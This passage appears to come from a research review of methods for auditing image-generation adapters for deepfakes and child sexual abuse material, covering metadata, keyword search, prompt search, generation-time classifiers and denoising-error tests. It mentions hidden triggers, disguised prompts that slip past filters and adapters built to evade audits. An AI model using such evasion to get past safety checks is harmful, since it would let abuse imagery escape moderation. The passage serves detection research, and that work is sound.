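Researchers have used labels to estimate how many models depict real people. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) used CivitAI's API to list every model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times in total. Of these models, 80% were LoRA adapters. The researchers generated no images, to avoid adding to the harm.

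A closer study of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and FLUX models on CivitAI and Hugging Face labelled each by hand from its name and description. Over 2,000 were for making deepfakes, defined here as images of identifiable people made without their consent. About 96% of these deepfake models targeted women. Deepfake models made up 29% of the FLUX models and 7% of the Stable Diffusion models, but the sample left out rarely downloaded models, so these percentages don't describe everything on the two sites.

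The total for CivitAI is probably about right. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) examined 221,304 adapters from the same site over roughly the same period and found 33,804 flagged "person of interest", the label for models of real people. The two figures are within 2% of each other even though they come from different labels, but they may not cover exactly the same models.

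A count of models based on their tags can be roughly right even when many individual tags are missing or wrong. Only about a fifth of the "Celebrity" models have a "male" or "female" tag, though nearly all depict someone male or female. Creators also apply the "Celebrity" tag to people who are not celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that relying on creators' tags can produce both false positives and false negatives.

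Labels also depend on what a site allows. At the time of the study, CivitAI banned sexual depictions of real people. Creators tagged 4,998 of the "Celebrity" models "sexy" but only 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). Hawkins and colleagues suspect that some creators disguise a sexual purpose to stay within the rules. In 2025 CivitAI banned all models of real people, and Wagner and Cetinic cite an investigation that found about 5,000 of them had moved to Hugging Face. The tag search that worked well in 2024 would presumably miss them there.

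For CSAM, public labels reveal even less. Hawkins and colleagues found no model designed to produce photorealistic depictions of minors, but they note that CivitAI reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for AI-generated CSAM. They do not conclude that such models are rare, because people usually share this material in more restricted settings that the study could not reach.

### Searching for words

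A moderator could search model pages for suspicious terms. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a search of CivitAI and Hugging Face for a handful of words associated with CSAM and intimate images made without consent returned over 29,000 models. Several are ordinary words with many innocent uses, and the paper acknowledges that a single term does not confirm what a model specialises in. The 29,000 models are therefore leads, and it is unclear what fraction of them closer inspection would confirm as made for such images.

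Reading the whole page works better than matching keywords alone. Wang and colleagues used 99 keywords from the sites' own policies to find 28,948 image generators, then had GPT-5 read each page and decide which prohibited uses, if any, it advertised. GPT-5 judged about one in six of the generators harmless. Two experts checked a random sample of 500. Compared with their labels, GPT-5 had a precision of 88%, meaning that about one in eight of the labels it assigned was wrong, and a recall of 94%.

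These are good results for a method that uses few resources, but they apply to pages that had already matched a suspicious keyword. Precision would probably be lower among ordinary uploads, where far fewer pages advertise anything prohibited. The 94% also leaves out every harmful model whose page contained none of the keywords.

Based on what model pages advertise, the classifier put 1,105 models in a category for sexual content involving minors. This total includes versions and copies as separate models. It does not show how many were trained on CSAM, which is what $y = 1$ means in Suriyakumar and colleagues' definition.

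Some suspicious words in a model's description have nothing to do with the model. Wang and colleagues found 12 models whose creators had pasted 107 politically sensitive phrases into the description. The creators said the phrases were meant to deter theft, because they could search for the odd text to find stolen copies, and a strictly moderated site might remove a copy automatically. An auditor who relied on keywords would wrongly flag these models as political.

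### Captions left in the file

The most informative metadata may be the training captions, which the uploader never meant as a description. Training an adapter requires a caption for every image, and most people generate them with software. Some training programs then save the captions, or a count of the words in them, in the file's header.

Wagner and Cetinic looked for training captions in the 40,000 most downloaded models on CivitAI. Among the models with readable captions, about half had at least one sexual tag, and roughly 5.6% had tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors. These captions are much closer to evidence of $y$ than anything on a model card, because they describe the training images.

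A suspicious tag gives a moderator good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove what the training images showed. Of the adapters whose captioning software the researchers tried to identify, more than 70% had captions typical of taggers trained on an anime art website. These taggers can mislabel pictures, and they may apply the same tag to a drawing as to a photograph. The tag may also describe only a few images out of hundreds.

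### Why metadata cannot settle the question, and why to use it anyway

Metadata cannot support a finding that an adapter is harmful or harmless, mainly because the uploader controls it and can write an innocent description for any adapter. Descriptions are also often missing. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of 942 repositories used to preserve copies of models, including banned models, had no model card or an empty one. Africa and colleagues add that files shared privately may never have had a description.

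An incriminating description deserves more weight. People occasionally add misleading words to attract attention or deter thieves, but few would falsely advertise that a model produces abuse images. Many creators are also open about what their models are for, and Wang and colleagues could collect nearly 24,000 models only because of such statements. A site that ignored them would miss the easiest cases. Checking a page takes almost no effort, creates no illegal image and works on the day of upload. Africa and colleagues are sceptical of metadata but still recommend reviewing it alongside their detector.

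Metadata can also provide evidence of intent for the new British offence, because a description may state a model's purpose in the maker's own words. It probably matters for the hosting site too, because a platform would struggle to claim it did not know what a file was if the uploader had said so on the page.

Descriptions and metadata are most useful to investigators for finding connections between models. Wang and colleagues traced one commercial campaign through 668 models on three sites and found that its operators had completed 914 commissions for custom models. Hawkins and colleagues found that a single account was behind 975 of the "Celebrity" models. Metadata can also help identify victims. Wang and colleagues found 16 models whose pages identify an online creator and state that the training pictures came from that person's social media.

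The header stays in the file unless someone removes it, so police who seize a computer may find captions and settings even when the original web page is gone. Metadata also helps with other audits, nearly all of which need the right base model. The page usually names that model, and testers can start with the trigger if it has been disclosed.

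## What prompting can show when the trigger is unknown and the target image is off limits

When an adapter's page doesn't list a trigger, a tester has to guess what to type to see what the adapter makes. Yuan and colleagues call this trigger uncertainty. It would limit prompting even if every image were legal to generate, so a harmless example is enough to explain it.

Suppose someone photographs a hand-painted teapot from twenty angles, captions each photograph "a vorpik teapot" and trains an adapter on them. A tester who has never heard of "vorpik" runs 1,000 prompts about kitchens, crockery and tea, and the painted teapot never appears. If a share $p$ of such prompts could call it up, the chance of this clean result would be

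$$(1-p)^{1000}$$

which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.3%. So the tester can be fairly confident that no more than three in a thousand prompts of this kind produce the painted teapot. But that is a fact about the tester's way of writing prompts. The adapter's maker types "a vorpik teapot" and gets the teapot nearly every time.

Trying every possible trigger is impractical. If the text encoder has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion strings of two tokens and 125 trillion of three. At one image per second, testing the two-token strings would take 79 years. The trigger could also be an ordinary word, such as "Thursday" in "a Thursday teapot", which a tester would have no more reason to try than thousands of others.

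A single picture of the painted teapot, however, would prove that the adapter can make it. Prompting can prove that a capability is present but not that it is absent. With CSAM, a tester may not lawfully obtain the image, which is the only result that would settle the question.

### Searching for the prompt automatically

A program can try prompts faster than a person and can learn from failed attempts. Yuan and colleagues tested three prompt-search methods on lawful concepts (50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters). They trained a LoRA adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on each concept, then checked whether they could use each method to identify what the adapter had learned.

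The simplest method runs a captioning program on pictures of the target and uses the captions as prompts. The second, PEZ, starts from a string of numerical vectors, adjusts them to fit the target and repeatedly replaces them with the nearest real tokens. The third, UnlearnDiff, also adjusts the prompt in small steps, guided by how well the model removes noise from pictures of the target. It was originally designed to check whether a model could still produce a concept that had supposedly been removed from it.

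Something then has to decide whether the generated pictures show the target. Yuan and colleagues tried a classifier that they had trained on the celebrities or cartoons, and the general-purpose model CLIP, which matches images to text. These are the results for celebrities:

| Search method | Image classifier | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate | Minutes per concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
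| Captioning | Trained | 53% | 6% | 0% | 1.3 |
| Captioning | CLIP | 57% | 32% | 18% | 1.3 |
| PEZ | Trained | 75% | 76% | 26% | 19 |
| PEZ | CLIP | 59% | 80% | 62% | 16 |
| UnlearnDiff | Trained | 58% | 92% | 76% | 34 |
| UnlearnDiff | CLIP | 51% | 98% | 96% | 26 |

The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and recall, assuming that half the cases were positive, which is consistent with the published precision. Under that assumption, guessing would be right 50% of the time. UnlearnDiff with CLIP found 98% of the concepts present, but only because it reported nearly every concept it looked for. PEZ with the trained classifier was the best of the six, but it was wrong a quarter of the time. A method by the same researchers that generates no images reached 92% accuracy.

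Cartoons were a little easier, but the elaborate searches did no better than captioning on them. With the trained classifier, captioning scored 79% and PEZ 77%. UnlearnDiff with CLIP scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Speed is a problem too. At 19 minutes per adapter, one such machine would need more than two years to check all 63,288 adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey for one celebrity. A platform could use many machines, but it would also have many concepts to look for.

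Yuan and colleagues then repeated the test with triggers that had nothing to do with the concept. One would expect this to make the search harder, and it made it easier. Captioning with the trained classifier went from 53% to 75% on celebrities, although the captions contained no trigger, and PEZ went from 75% to 82%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the adapters had memorised these concepts more strongly. Whatever the reason, the learned faces often appeared without the word that was supposed to call them up, so an odd trigger is a leaky lock. An auditor can't count on the leak, though, because nobody had optimised these adapters to escape detection. (Africa and colleagues look for hidden-trigger adapters in the weights, which avoids the guessing altogether.)

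For CSAM there is a more basic obstacle, since all three searches and the trained classifier need pictures of the target.

### Why the image classifier gets it wrong

The trained classifier correctly classified 89% of the celebrity pictures and 98% of the cartoon pictures in its own dataset, but it did much worse as part of an audit. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to what they call concept drift, which occurs because classifiers are trained on natural images and then applied to synthetic ones. A generated face may have smeared features or a texture that no camera produces. Prompt searches make this worse because they often produce unnatural strings of words, which can generate pictures unlike anything in the training set.

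Another weakness of CLIP in this role is that it gives each image the best-fitting label, so a blurry face that resembles nobody in particular is still labeled with a person's name.

The chance of a false success grows with the number of images a search tries. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts 2% of unrelated images, a respectable rate for a single image. A search that tries 100 independent, unrelated images and stops at the first acceptance will report a false success about 87% of the time, since $1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$. Tries in a real search aren't independent, but the false success rate may be even higher, because a search guided by the classifier can drift towards images that the classifier wrongly accepts.

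Some of the false alarms may correctly identify the person in the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on images of many famous people before anyone fine-tuned it, so an extensive search might produce a recognisable film star from an adapter trained on somebody else. The test counts this as an error because the model can generate the star but wasn't fine-tuned to do so. UnlearnDiff was built to find whatever a model can still generate, so it is poorly suited to identifying what a particular adapter added.

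### Testing the parts separately

A model that can depict both children and adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, so an auditor could test for each ability separately. The auditor uses one set of prompts for clothed children in everyday scenes and another for nude adults. If the model can generate both, the auditor infers that it might be able to combine them, without ever prompting for the combination.

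*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) examines a defence based on the same reasoning. It removes pictures of children from the training data so that the model lacks one of the parts it would need to combine. The researchers trained models from scratch with and without this filtering, then measured how hard it was to obtain a lawful combination, a child wearing glasses. According to a summary by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, filtering added at most ten queries to the search. As a side effect, the filtered models had more trouble generating playgrounds, and generating young women when the prompt was just "woman".

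Checking the parts is lawful and gives a rough idea of a base model's risk, but it is much less informative about an adapter. Most general-purpose models can draw children and many can draw nude adults, and an adapter trained only on landscapes inherits both abilities from the model it runs on. To show that the adapter had changed something, the auditor would have to run the same prompts on the base model alone. Even if the results differed, the auditor would learn little about which training images caused the difference.

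A model that can't generate one part of the target image may still be unsafe. The filtering study found that fine-tuning can restore that ability even when the filter has caught every picture of a child, and a user can also load a second adapter that supplies it.

Testing the parts is still possible where the law bars even partial generation of the prohibited image, because the tester never tries to make one. But the tester cannot be sure what a suspect adapter will produce from a harmless prompt. The celebrity adapters produced the faces they had learned when given plain captions, and an adapter trained on abuse images might likewise produce abuse images when given the prompt "a child wearing glasses".

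### When a lawful prompt gives an unlawful picture

Text-to-image models can generate CSAM unintentionally even when they have not been fine-tuned to produce it. In *Systematic Analysis of the Unintentional CSAM-Generation-Potential of Text-to-Image Models*, Göller and Steinebach (2026) tested six prominent models that had not been fine-tuned for this purpose. According to *Unabsichtlich KI-generierte Kinder- und Jugendpornografie* (2026), a press release from Fraunhofer SIT, the German institute where both work, they generated 400,000 erotic images with prompts that always specified adults, either by an age such as 18 or 20 or by a phrase such as "young adults". They then ran age-estimation software on the images.

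All six models produced people whom the software classed as minors. The share varied by model, reaching as high as 36%, and was highest for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image. The models tended to make people with light skin look younger than others, and faces often looked much younger than bodies.

This doesn't mean that 36% of the pictures are CSAM. The software estimates apparent age, and when a prompt asks for an 18-year-old, an error of a few months is enough to misclassify the person as a minor. Because of the mismatch between faces and bodies, the estimate can also depend on which of the two the software uses. Age-estimation tools presumably have some of the same trouble with synthetic faces as the celebrity classifier had. Still, borderline errors alone can't easily explain a share this large, and a court judging a particular picture would not consider the age given in the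 prompt.

The researchers limited the legal and human risks by requesting only images of adults and using software to check ages, but they could not prevent the pictures from being generated. Fraunhofer SIT itself warns that someone who accidentally makes and stores such images may be committing a crime in Germany, and advises deleting them quickly. An auditor who repeated the experiment now, knowing of the 36%, could hardly call the result an accident. Auditors told to generate only lawful content can therefore follow that rule when writing prompts, but cannot fully apply it to outputs.

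These results also give auditors a reason to compare an adapter with its base model. If an adapter for adult content produces young-looking people, the cause may be the base model. Without that comparison, an auditor could mistake an ordinary flaw in Stable Diffusion 3.5 for evidence that somebody trained the adapter on images of children.

### Stopping before there is a picture

Another possibility is to start generating an image and stop early. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposes In-Generation Detection, which lets a service block a harmful image while the model is still making it. The model's noise estimate depends on the prompt, so the method feeds the estimate from step 5 of 50 to a small neural network, which classifies the request as harmful or harmless, and stops generation if the request is classified as harmful.

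The classifier was trained on 1,400 harmful prompts, covering sexual content, violence, self-harm and four other categories, and 1,400 captions of ordinary photographs. It correctly classified 91% of new prompts and 94% of a second set, which included sexual prompts that attack programs had disguised to slip past text filters. The method is attractive because the model still has to start drawing the same thing when a prompt is disguised.

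In-Generation Detection's lead over other methods is smaller than the accuracy figures suggest. GuardT2I, a filter that works on the encoded prompt, averaged only 58% accuracy in the same tests, but its AUROC was 0.92, against 0.97 for In-Generation Detection. GuardT2I therefore ranked the prompts nearly as well, and its low accuracy is mostly due to a badly placed threshold.

The false positive rates also vary widely between tests. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the classifier blocked 26% of harmless requests in one test with undisguised sexual prompts and 6% in another, though both sets came from the same collection. Each test had only 100 or 200 prompts of each kind. In the main experiments, every harmful prompt came from one collection and every harmless one from another, so part of the classifier's success may come from differences in how the two collections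 are written.

The method does not solve the problem of an unknown trigger in an adapter audit. It classifies what the model is doing in response to a particular prompt, so without the trigger there may be nothing harmful to detect. Yang and colleagues tested it on three versions of Stable Diffusion, but not on adapters with hidden behaviour. Training it to detect CSAM would require someone to enter prompts for CSAM and let the model begin generating images from them.

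Stopping at step 5 leaves a latent that is still mostly noise, which is probably legally safer than a finished one. But an auditor cannot use the method where the law bars partial generation or treats the prompt itself as an attempt. A commercial service is in a different position because its users type the prompts and it is trying to stop them.

### What testers can do when the images are legal

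Research on other kinds of harmful content gives an idea of the evidence that auditors of CSAM models lack. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested five open models, including community fine-tunes made to get around content restrictions. They switched off the external safety filters, generated images from harmful prompts and had people assess 1,500 of them.

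| Type of prompt | Share of images that people judged harmful |
|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% |
| Sexually explicit content | 47.6% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% |

Human reviewers found patterns in the images that a score would have hidden. For example, most of the harmful images from self-harm prompts showed graphic violence. The community fine-tunes were especially likely to produce explicit images when prompted for them. With FLUX.1-dev, one of the more capable models, 30.9% of the images were both harmful and clearly realistic.

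The researchers also used the human judgments to check automated moderation tools. The tools were usually right when they flagged an image, but they missed a substantial part of what people considered harmful and were particularly weak on stereotypes and hate. An auditor relying on the tools alone would have reported the models as much safer than people judged them to be. For CSAM, software is often the only way to review images that an auditor could propose, and hardly anyone is allowed to check its results by looking at the images.

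Evaluators who can generate images more freely still may not know the trigger. The percentages describe how these models responded to these prompts. A sixth model with an undisclosed trigger for gore might have scored as well as the others or better.

### Classifiers that need a finished image

Companies already have software for recognising CSAM, and it is improving. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends both hash matching, which finds known abuse images, and classifiers, which flag possible abuse in images that nobody has catalogued. A newly generated image is not on any hash list, so only a classifier is likely to catch it.

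OpenAI has also released its own classifier. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that the classifier gives each image a risk score, which helps reviewers decide what to look at first, and a separate signal that the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI says the classifier would send reviewers 48% fewer images than its existing system while finding about the same number of abusive ones. In a test on images from real use, reviewers confirmed 72% of its flags as previously unknown CSAM, according to El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil*.

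UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes the 48% as a fall in false flags, but the other figures fit a fall in all flags better. Finding the same number of abusive images with 48% fewer flags would make each flag 1.9 times as likely to be right, which is close to the "about twice" that OpenAI reports. UA.News also reports that people must still review the results, and that OpenAI will not give the tool to individual developers who lack training in handling such material.

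None of this helps an auditor with an untested adapter. The classifier needs a picture as input, so the auditor would first have to generate the image that the law prohibits. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes a monitor with the same limitation. It checks the final image and can keep it from the user, but only after the system has generated it.

Output classifiers are more useful when other people supply the images. A moderator can run one on the sample images an uploader has posted, and the police can run one on the images on a seized computer. A site that lets users run adapters on its servers could also record which adapter was loaded whenever its monitor blocked an image. If several users had images blocked while using the same adapter, the site would have good reason to examine it. The site would not need to guess the trigger, because users who knew it would have typed it in. But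 this evidence arrives only after people have started using the adapter, and it misses anyone who downloads the file and runs it at home, as offenders have good reason to do.

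## Evidence from denoising errors on reference images

An auditor who already has pictures of a concept can test an adapter for it without knowing the trigger or generating an image. The auditor adds noise to one of the pictures and has both the base model and the adapted model estimate that noise. If the adapter has learned the concept, the adapted model's estimate should be more accurate than the base model's. Yuan and colleagues use this idea in Prompt-Agnostic Image-Free Auditing (PAIA). The method is "image-free" in that it generates no images, but it needs about ten reference images of the concept.

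### Subtracting the base model's error

Let $W$ be the weights of the base model and $W'$ the weights with the adapter loaded. The auditor mixes known noise $\epsilon_0$ into the latent of a reference image $x$, which gives the noisy latent $z_t$, and supplies some prompt $p$. Averaged over the set of reference images $D$, the calibrated error at step $t$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^t_{ce} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D}\big[\,\|\epsilon_{W'}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_0\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{W}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_0\|^2\,\big]$$

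A negative value means the adapter has made the model better at removing noise from these pictures. Yuan and colleagues also divide by the base model's error so they can compare different steps. If the result falls below a threshold, the auditor concludes that the adapter has learned the concept.

Suppose an adapter has learned the hand-painted teapot from the previous section, and the auditor tests it with photographs of that teapot and of a bicycle. These numbers are invented:

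| Reference images | Base model's error | Adapted model's error | Calibrated error | As a share of the base error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painted teapot (learned) | 0.200 | 0.140 | −0.060 | −30% |
| Bicycle (not learned) | 0.100 | 0.101 | +0.001 | +1% |

With a threshold of −10%, the auditor correctly concludes that the adapter has learned the teapot and not the bicycle. From the adapted model's error alone, the auditor would conclude the opposite, because that error is lower for the bicycle. The bicycle photographs are easier to denoise, perhaps because they have plain backgrounds.

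Joseph and Hoshen (2026), in *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, show that subtracting the base model's error can greatly improve membership inference, the test for whether a particular image was in the training set. For a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 fine-tuned on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the log errors of the fine-tuned and base models had a correlation of 0.989, so nearly all the variation in error came from how hard each image was to denoise. The fine-tuned model's error alone identified training images with an AUROC of 0.77. Subtracting the base model's log error raised this to more than 0.99, without using any captions.

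However, recognising a training image is easier than recognising a concept. PAIA works only if the adapter also reduces the model's denoising errors on pictures outside the training set. In Joseph and Hoshen's experiment, the errors on MS-COCO photographs outside the training set hardly changed. MS-COCO has no single subject, whereas twenty photographs of one celebrity all show the same face. The method therefore probably works best when the concept is narrow and the reference images closely resemble the training images.

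### The conflict between early and late steps

The models need a prompt even to estimate noise, and the auditor may not know the right one. How much this matters depends on the step. A model generates an image by moving from large $t$ to small $t$, so the early steps have the most noise. They determine the picture's content and layout, and the late steps add detail. When Yuan and colleagues used the original training prompts, the calibrated error separated learned from unlearned concepts best in the early steps, but the prompt also has the most influence there.

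They explain this by examining cross-attention, the part of the network that reads the prompt. At location $i$ in the latent, its output is

$$Y_i = S_i\,p\,W_V$$

where $S_i$ is a list of attention weights, one for each token, that add up to 1. Changing the prompt can change the output in two ways: by redistributing the attention weights, or by changing the token values $pW_V$ that they multiply. The size of the redistribution depends on the matrix

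$$\mathrm{diag}(S_i) - S_i S_i^{T}$$

If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5, every entry in this matrix has size 0.25. If the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, every entry has size 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. So once nearly all the attention is on one token, a small change to the prompt barely changes the weights.

This calculation alone doesn't show that the prompt stops mattering, because the token values can still change. Yuan and colleagues prove only an upper limit on the prompt's effect. But they also measured the attention weights, and in the late steps most of the attention went to the marker that opens every prompt. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 computes each token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the opening marker has the same vector whatever the user types. If nearly all the attention is on that marker, the prompt can have only a small effect.

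The auditor would like to use the early steps for their information about the concept without having to guess the prompt. Yuan and colleagues' solution is to put the base model's cross-attention weights back into the adapted model for the early steps. Calling the resulting weights $W''$, they define the conditional calibrated error as

$$\mathcal{L}^t_{cce} = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon_{W'}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_0\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{W}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_0\|^2\big] & \text{if } t \le T/2 \\[4pt] \mathbb{E}\big[\|\epsilon_{W''}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_0\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{W}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_0\|^2\big] & \text{if } t > T/2 \end{cases}$$

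In the early half, both models now process the prompt through identical layers, so a poor prompt should hurt them about equally. Any remaining difference comes mainly from the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another. However, the early half leaves out whatever the adapter learned in its cross-attention layers. The conditional version still did better than the plain calibrated error in most tests.

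### The audit step by step

To audit an adapter for one concept, the auditor does the following:

1. Collect images of things that the adapter is unlikely to have learned, and compute the conditional calibrated error of each image at a range of steps.
2. Train an outlier detector on these errors, so that it captures how the errors normally look for concepts the adapter has not learned.
3. Compute the same errors for about ten reference images of the target concept.
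4. If the detector classes the errors from step 3 as outliers, conclude that the adapter has learned the concept.

A program that captions each image can supply the prompts. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, such captions worked almost as well as the original training prompts. An empty prompt, or five stock phrases such as "natural lighting" and "best quality", did only slightly worse.

The outlier detector is an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random points. Unusual items tend to end up alone after fewer splits than typical ones. Yuan and colleagues train it only on irrelevant images because setting a threshold in the usual way would require more pictures of the target than most uploaders provide. They found 120 irrelevant images were enough.

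An Isolation Forest detects anything unusual, not only improvements. It could flag a set of reference images because the adapter made the model worse at denoising them, or because they are drawings and the irrelevant images are photographs. Yuan and colleagues reduced the second risk by using irrelevant images from the same category as the reference images, such as other celebrities. An auditor would need to match the images just as carefully.

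Accuracy also depends heavily on the choice of detector. On the celebrity adapters, Isolation Forest was right 92% of the time, and two alternatives were right 89% and 90% of the time. A Gaussian mixture model, another standard way to find outliers, was right only 53% of the time because it flagged almost everything. Yuan and colleagues could measure this because they knew what each adapter had learned. An auditor with no labelled examples of the target would have to assume that the best detector for celebrities is also the best for the target.

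### Results on adapters with known training images

Yuan and colleagues first tested PAIA on the same 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters used in the prompt searches. They held out half the pictures of each from training and used those for the audit. The results were similar whether an adapter had learned one, two or three concepts. They report 320 models in total, but the groups they describe add up to 240.

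For another set of adapters, they used triggers that had nothing to do with the concept. These are the results for adapters with one concept each:

| Concepts | Trigger | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Related | 92% | 94% | 10% |
| Cartoons | Related | 92% | 100% | 16% |
| Celebrities | Unrelated | 94% | 100% | 12% |
| Cartoons | Unrelated | 92% | 100% | 16% |

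The false positive rates again follow from the published accuracy and recall if half the tests were positive. (For cartoons with related triggers, the paper's commentary gives slightly different numbers from its table, with 91% accuracy and 94% recall.)

PAIA was more accurate than any of the prompt searches on both kinds of concept. It also performed well with unrelated triggers, as it should, since it doesn't use the trigger. But unrelated triggers may have been an easier test, since the best prompt searches also improved on them.

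The false positive rates are high for a screening tool, and the estimates are imprecise. If the 10% rate comes from five wrong flags in 50 tests, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. The cartoon results are even less certain because they cover only ten characters.

Yuan and colleagues describe PAIA as 18 to 40 times faster than existing methods, but that figure excludes the first two steps. Checking an adapter for its first concept takes about eight minutes, which is two to four times faster than the elaborate prompt searches but slower than simple captioning. Each further concept takes less than a minute. At those speeds, one machine would need almost a year to check the 63,288 adapters in Africa and colleagues' survey for one concept, and about 40 days for each additional concept.

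### Results on adapters from CivitAI

The second experiment used adapters that other people had made. Yuan and colleagues downloaded popular Stable Diffusion 1.5 adapters from CivitAI in four categories, then removed duplicates and adapters for artistic styles, which left 690. They tested each adapter with ten images of its concept and ten unrelated images.

| Category | Adapters | Accuracy | Concepts missed | False flags |
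|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% | 12 | 9 |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% | 5 | 4 |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% | 5 | 11 |
| Films | 179 | 92.7% | 11 | 15 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming each adapter was judged once on its own concept and once on unrelated images. The published figures fit this assumption exactly. Overall, PAIA missed 33 of 690 concepts (4.8%) and raised 39 false flags (5.7%).

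These adapters came from many makers with different habits, so it is encouraging that the method did at least as well on them as on the researchers' own. But the test was easier in one respect, because the negative images were unrelated to the adapter's concept. Many of the errors involved closely related concepts, such as two from the same film series (the paper's example is Star Wars) or two by the same creator.

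All these adapters ran on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the most common base for adapters on CivitAI when Yuan and colleagues collected their data. Most of the adapters in Africa and colleagues' more recent survey run on FLUX, which estimates the direction from noise to image instead of the noise itself. Simple algebra converts one estimate into the other, as Joseph and Hoshen explain. FLUX's joint attention layers are a bigger obstacle. They process text and image together, so FLUX has no separate cross-attention weights for the auditor to restore, and someone would have to redesign and retest that part of the method.

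### The difficulty with CSAM

Suriyakumar and colleagues object that PAIA requires images of the target concept, which would be unlawful for CSAM. Most auditors therefore can't use PAIA to test for CSAM, even though it generates no images, because they can't legally possess the ten images it needs.

A hotline could not get around this by adding the noise itself and sending platforms only the noisy latents. To calculate the error, a platform would also need the exact noise $\epsilon_0$, and anyone with both could rearrange the mixing formula to recover the original latent and decode it back into the abuse image. Sending both might well count in law as sending the picture.

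An auditor could use lawful substitutes as reference images, testing an adapter with ordinary pictures of children and, separately, with adult pornography, but this would change what the test measures. Positive results on both would justify a closer look, though many combinations of lawful training images could produce them.

Even with the right reference images, an auditor can use PAIA only to check whether an adapter has learned the concept in those images, not whether it contains anything harmful at all. A platform could test for many concepts, but the false flags would add up. If a harmless adapter has a 5.7% chance of a false flag on each concept, and the errors are independent, testing it for 20 concepts would produce at least one false flag about 69% of the time.

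PAIA's result also falls somewhere between evidence of specialisation and evidence of capability. Yuan and colleagues set out to test what a model can generate, but their measure subtracts what the base model could already do. If the base model could already produce CSAM, that ability would not raise the score of an adapter loaded on top of it. The result is therefore closer to evidence of what the adapter's maker trained it on.

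A lower error on abuse images is still not proof that an adapter was trained on CSAM, because training on closely related concepts might also lower it. An adapter trained on adult pornography might do so because the two kinds of image have much in common. So might an adapter trained on innocent photographs of a child who resembles one in the reference set. Yuan and colleagues did not test pairs like these, which are the comparisons that matter most for CSAM.

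Finally, Yuan and colleagues assume that makers have not deliberately optimised their adapters to escape an audit. They believe this is true of most uploads to public sites and leave concealment to future work. The unrelated triggers were only a simple form of concealment. People who make CSAM adapters have an obvious motive to hide what they have done, so PAIA's accuracy on celebrities may overstate how well it would detect CSAM adapters.

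*Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models*, which addresses CameraForensics' problem, proposes combining several kinds of evidence. One kind comes from classifying a model's trajectory, the series of latents it passes through while denoising. The paper leaves controlled experiments to future work, so it is too early to say how this approach compares with PAIA.

### If an authorised body held the images

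One could reply to Suriyakumar and colleagues that some organisations hold abuse images lawfully. A hotline or police force could run PAIA itself without generating new abuse images. The noise estimate at any step could be converted into a guess at the finished picture, but that guess would mostly reconstruct an image the organisation already had.

Platforms would have to send adapters to where the images are held, since the images could not leave. Suriyakumar and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested their detector on real CSAM adapters, which stayed with authorised organisations. Their experience also suggests that secure facilities can be short of computing power. For the FLUX adapters, they could run only four random inputs through each model, compared with 512 for the other two base models, partly because of computing limits and partly for security.

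The organisation would also need carefully chosen comparison images, including adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children, to distinguish CSAM from the most similar lawful images. It would need some adapters known to be abusive, to check that the method works. And it would have to choose which abuse images to use as references. If an offender trained an adapter on one child, pictures of other children might show little or no drop in error. A varied reference set would help, but it would use images of more victims, which is an ethical drawback even if no staff have to look at them.

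Such an organisation might learn more from Joseph and Hoshen's test, which checks whether particular images were used in training. A match would be direct evidence that someone had trained the adapter on prohibited material. With ten noise samples per image and a false positive rate of 1%, the test identified 97% to 99.8% of the training images in three lawful datasets.

At those rates, the method would be more useful for checking a specific suspicion than for a general search. Suppose police suspect that an adapter was trained on a known series of 30 images of one victim. They should expect about 29 matches if it was, and fewer than one if it was not. Comparing the same adapter with a million known abuse images would produce about 10,000 false matches, which would far outnumber the 29 real ones.

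Errors on pictures from the same series are probably correlated, so actual counts would vary more than this. The test also cannot detect an adapter trained entirely on images that the police have never seen. Joseph and Hoshen tested it only on lawful pictures and Stable Diffusion 1.4, so an authorised body would have to test how well it works on abuse images and newer models.

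## Evidence from internal activations

PAIA needs pictures of the suspected concept, so most auditors cannot use it to look for CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues designed Gaussian probing for auditors who have neither the pictures nor the trigger. Their study is the only one to report a test on real CSAM adapters.

### From random noise to a verdict

The method has five steps:

1. Draw an array of random noise the size of a latent. Each array is one probe.
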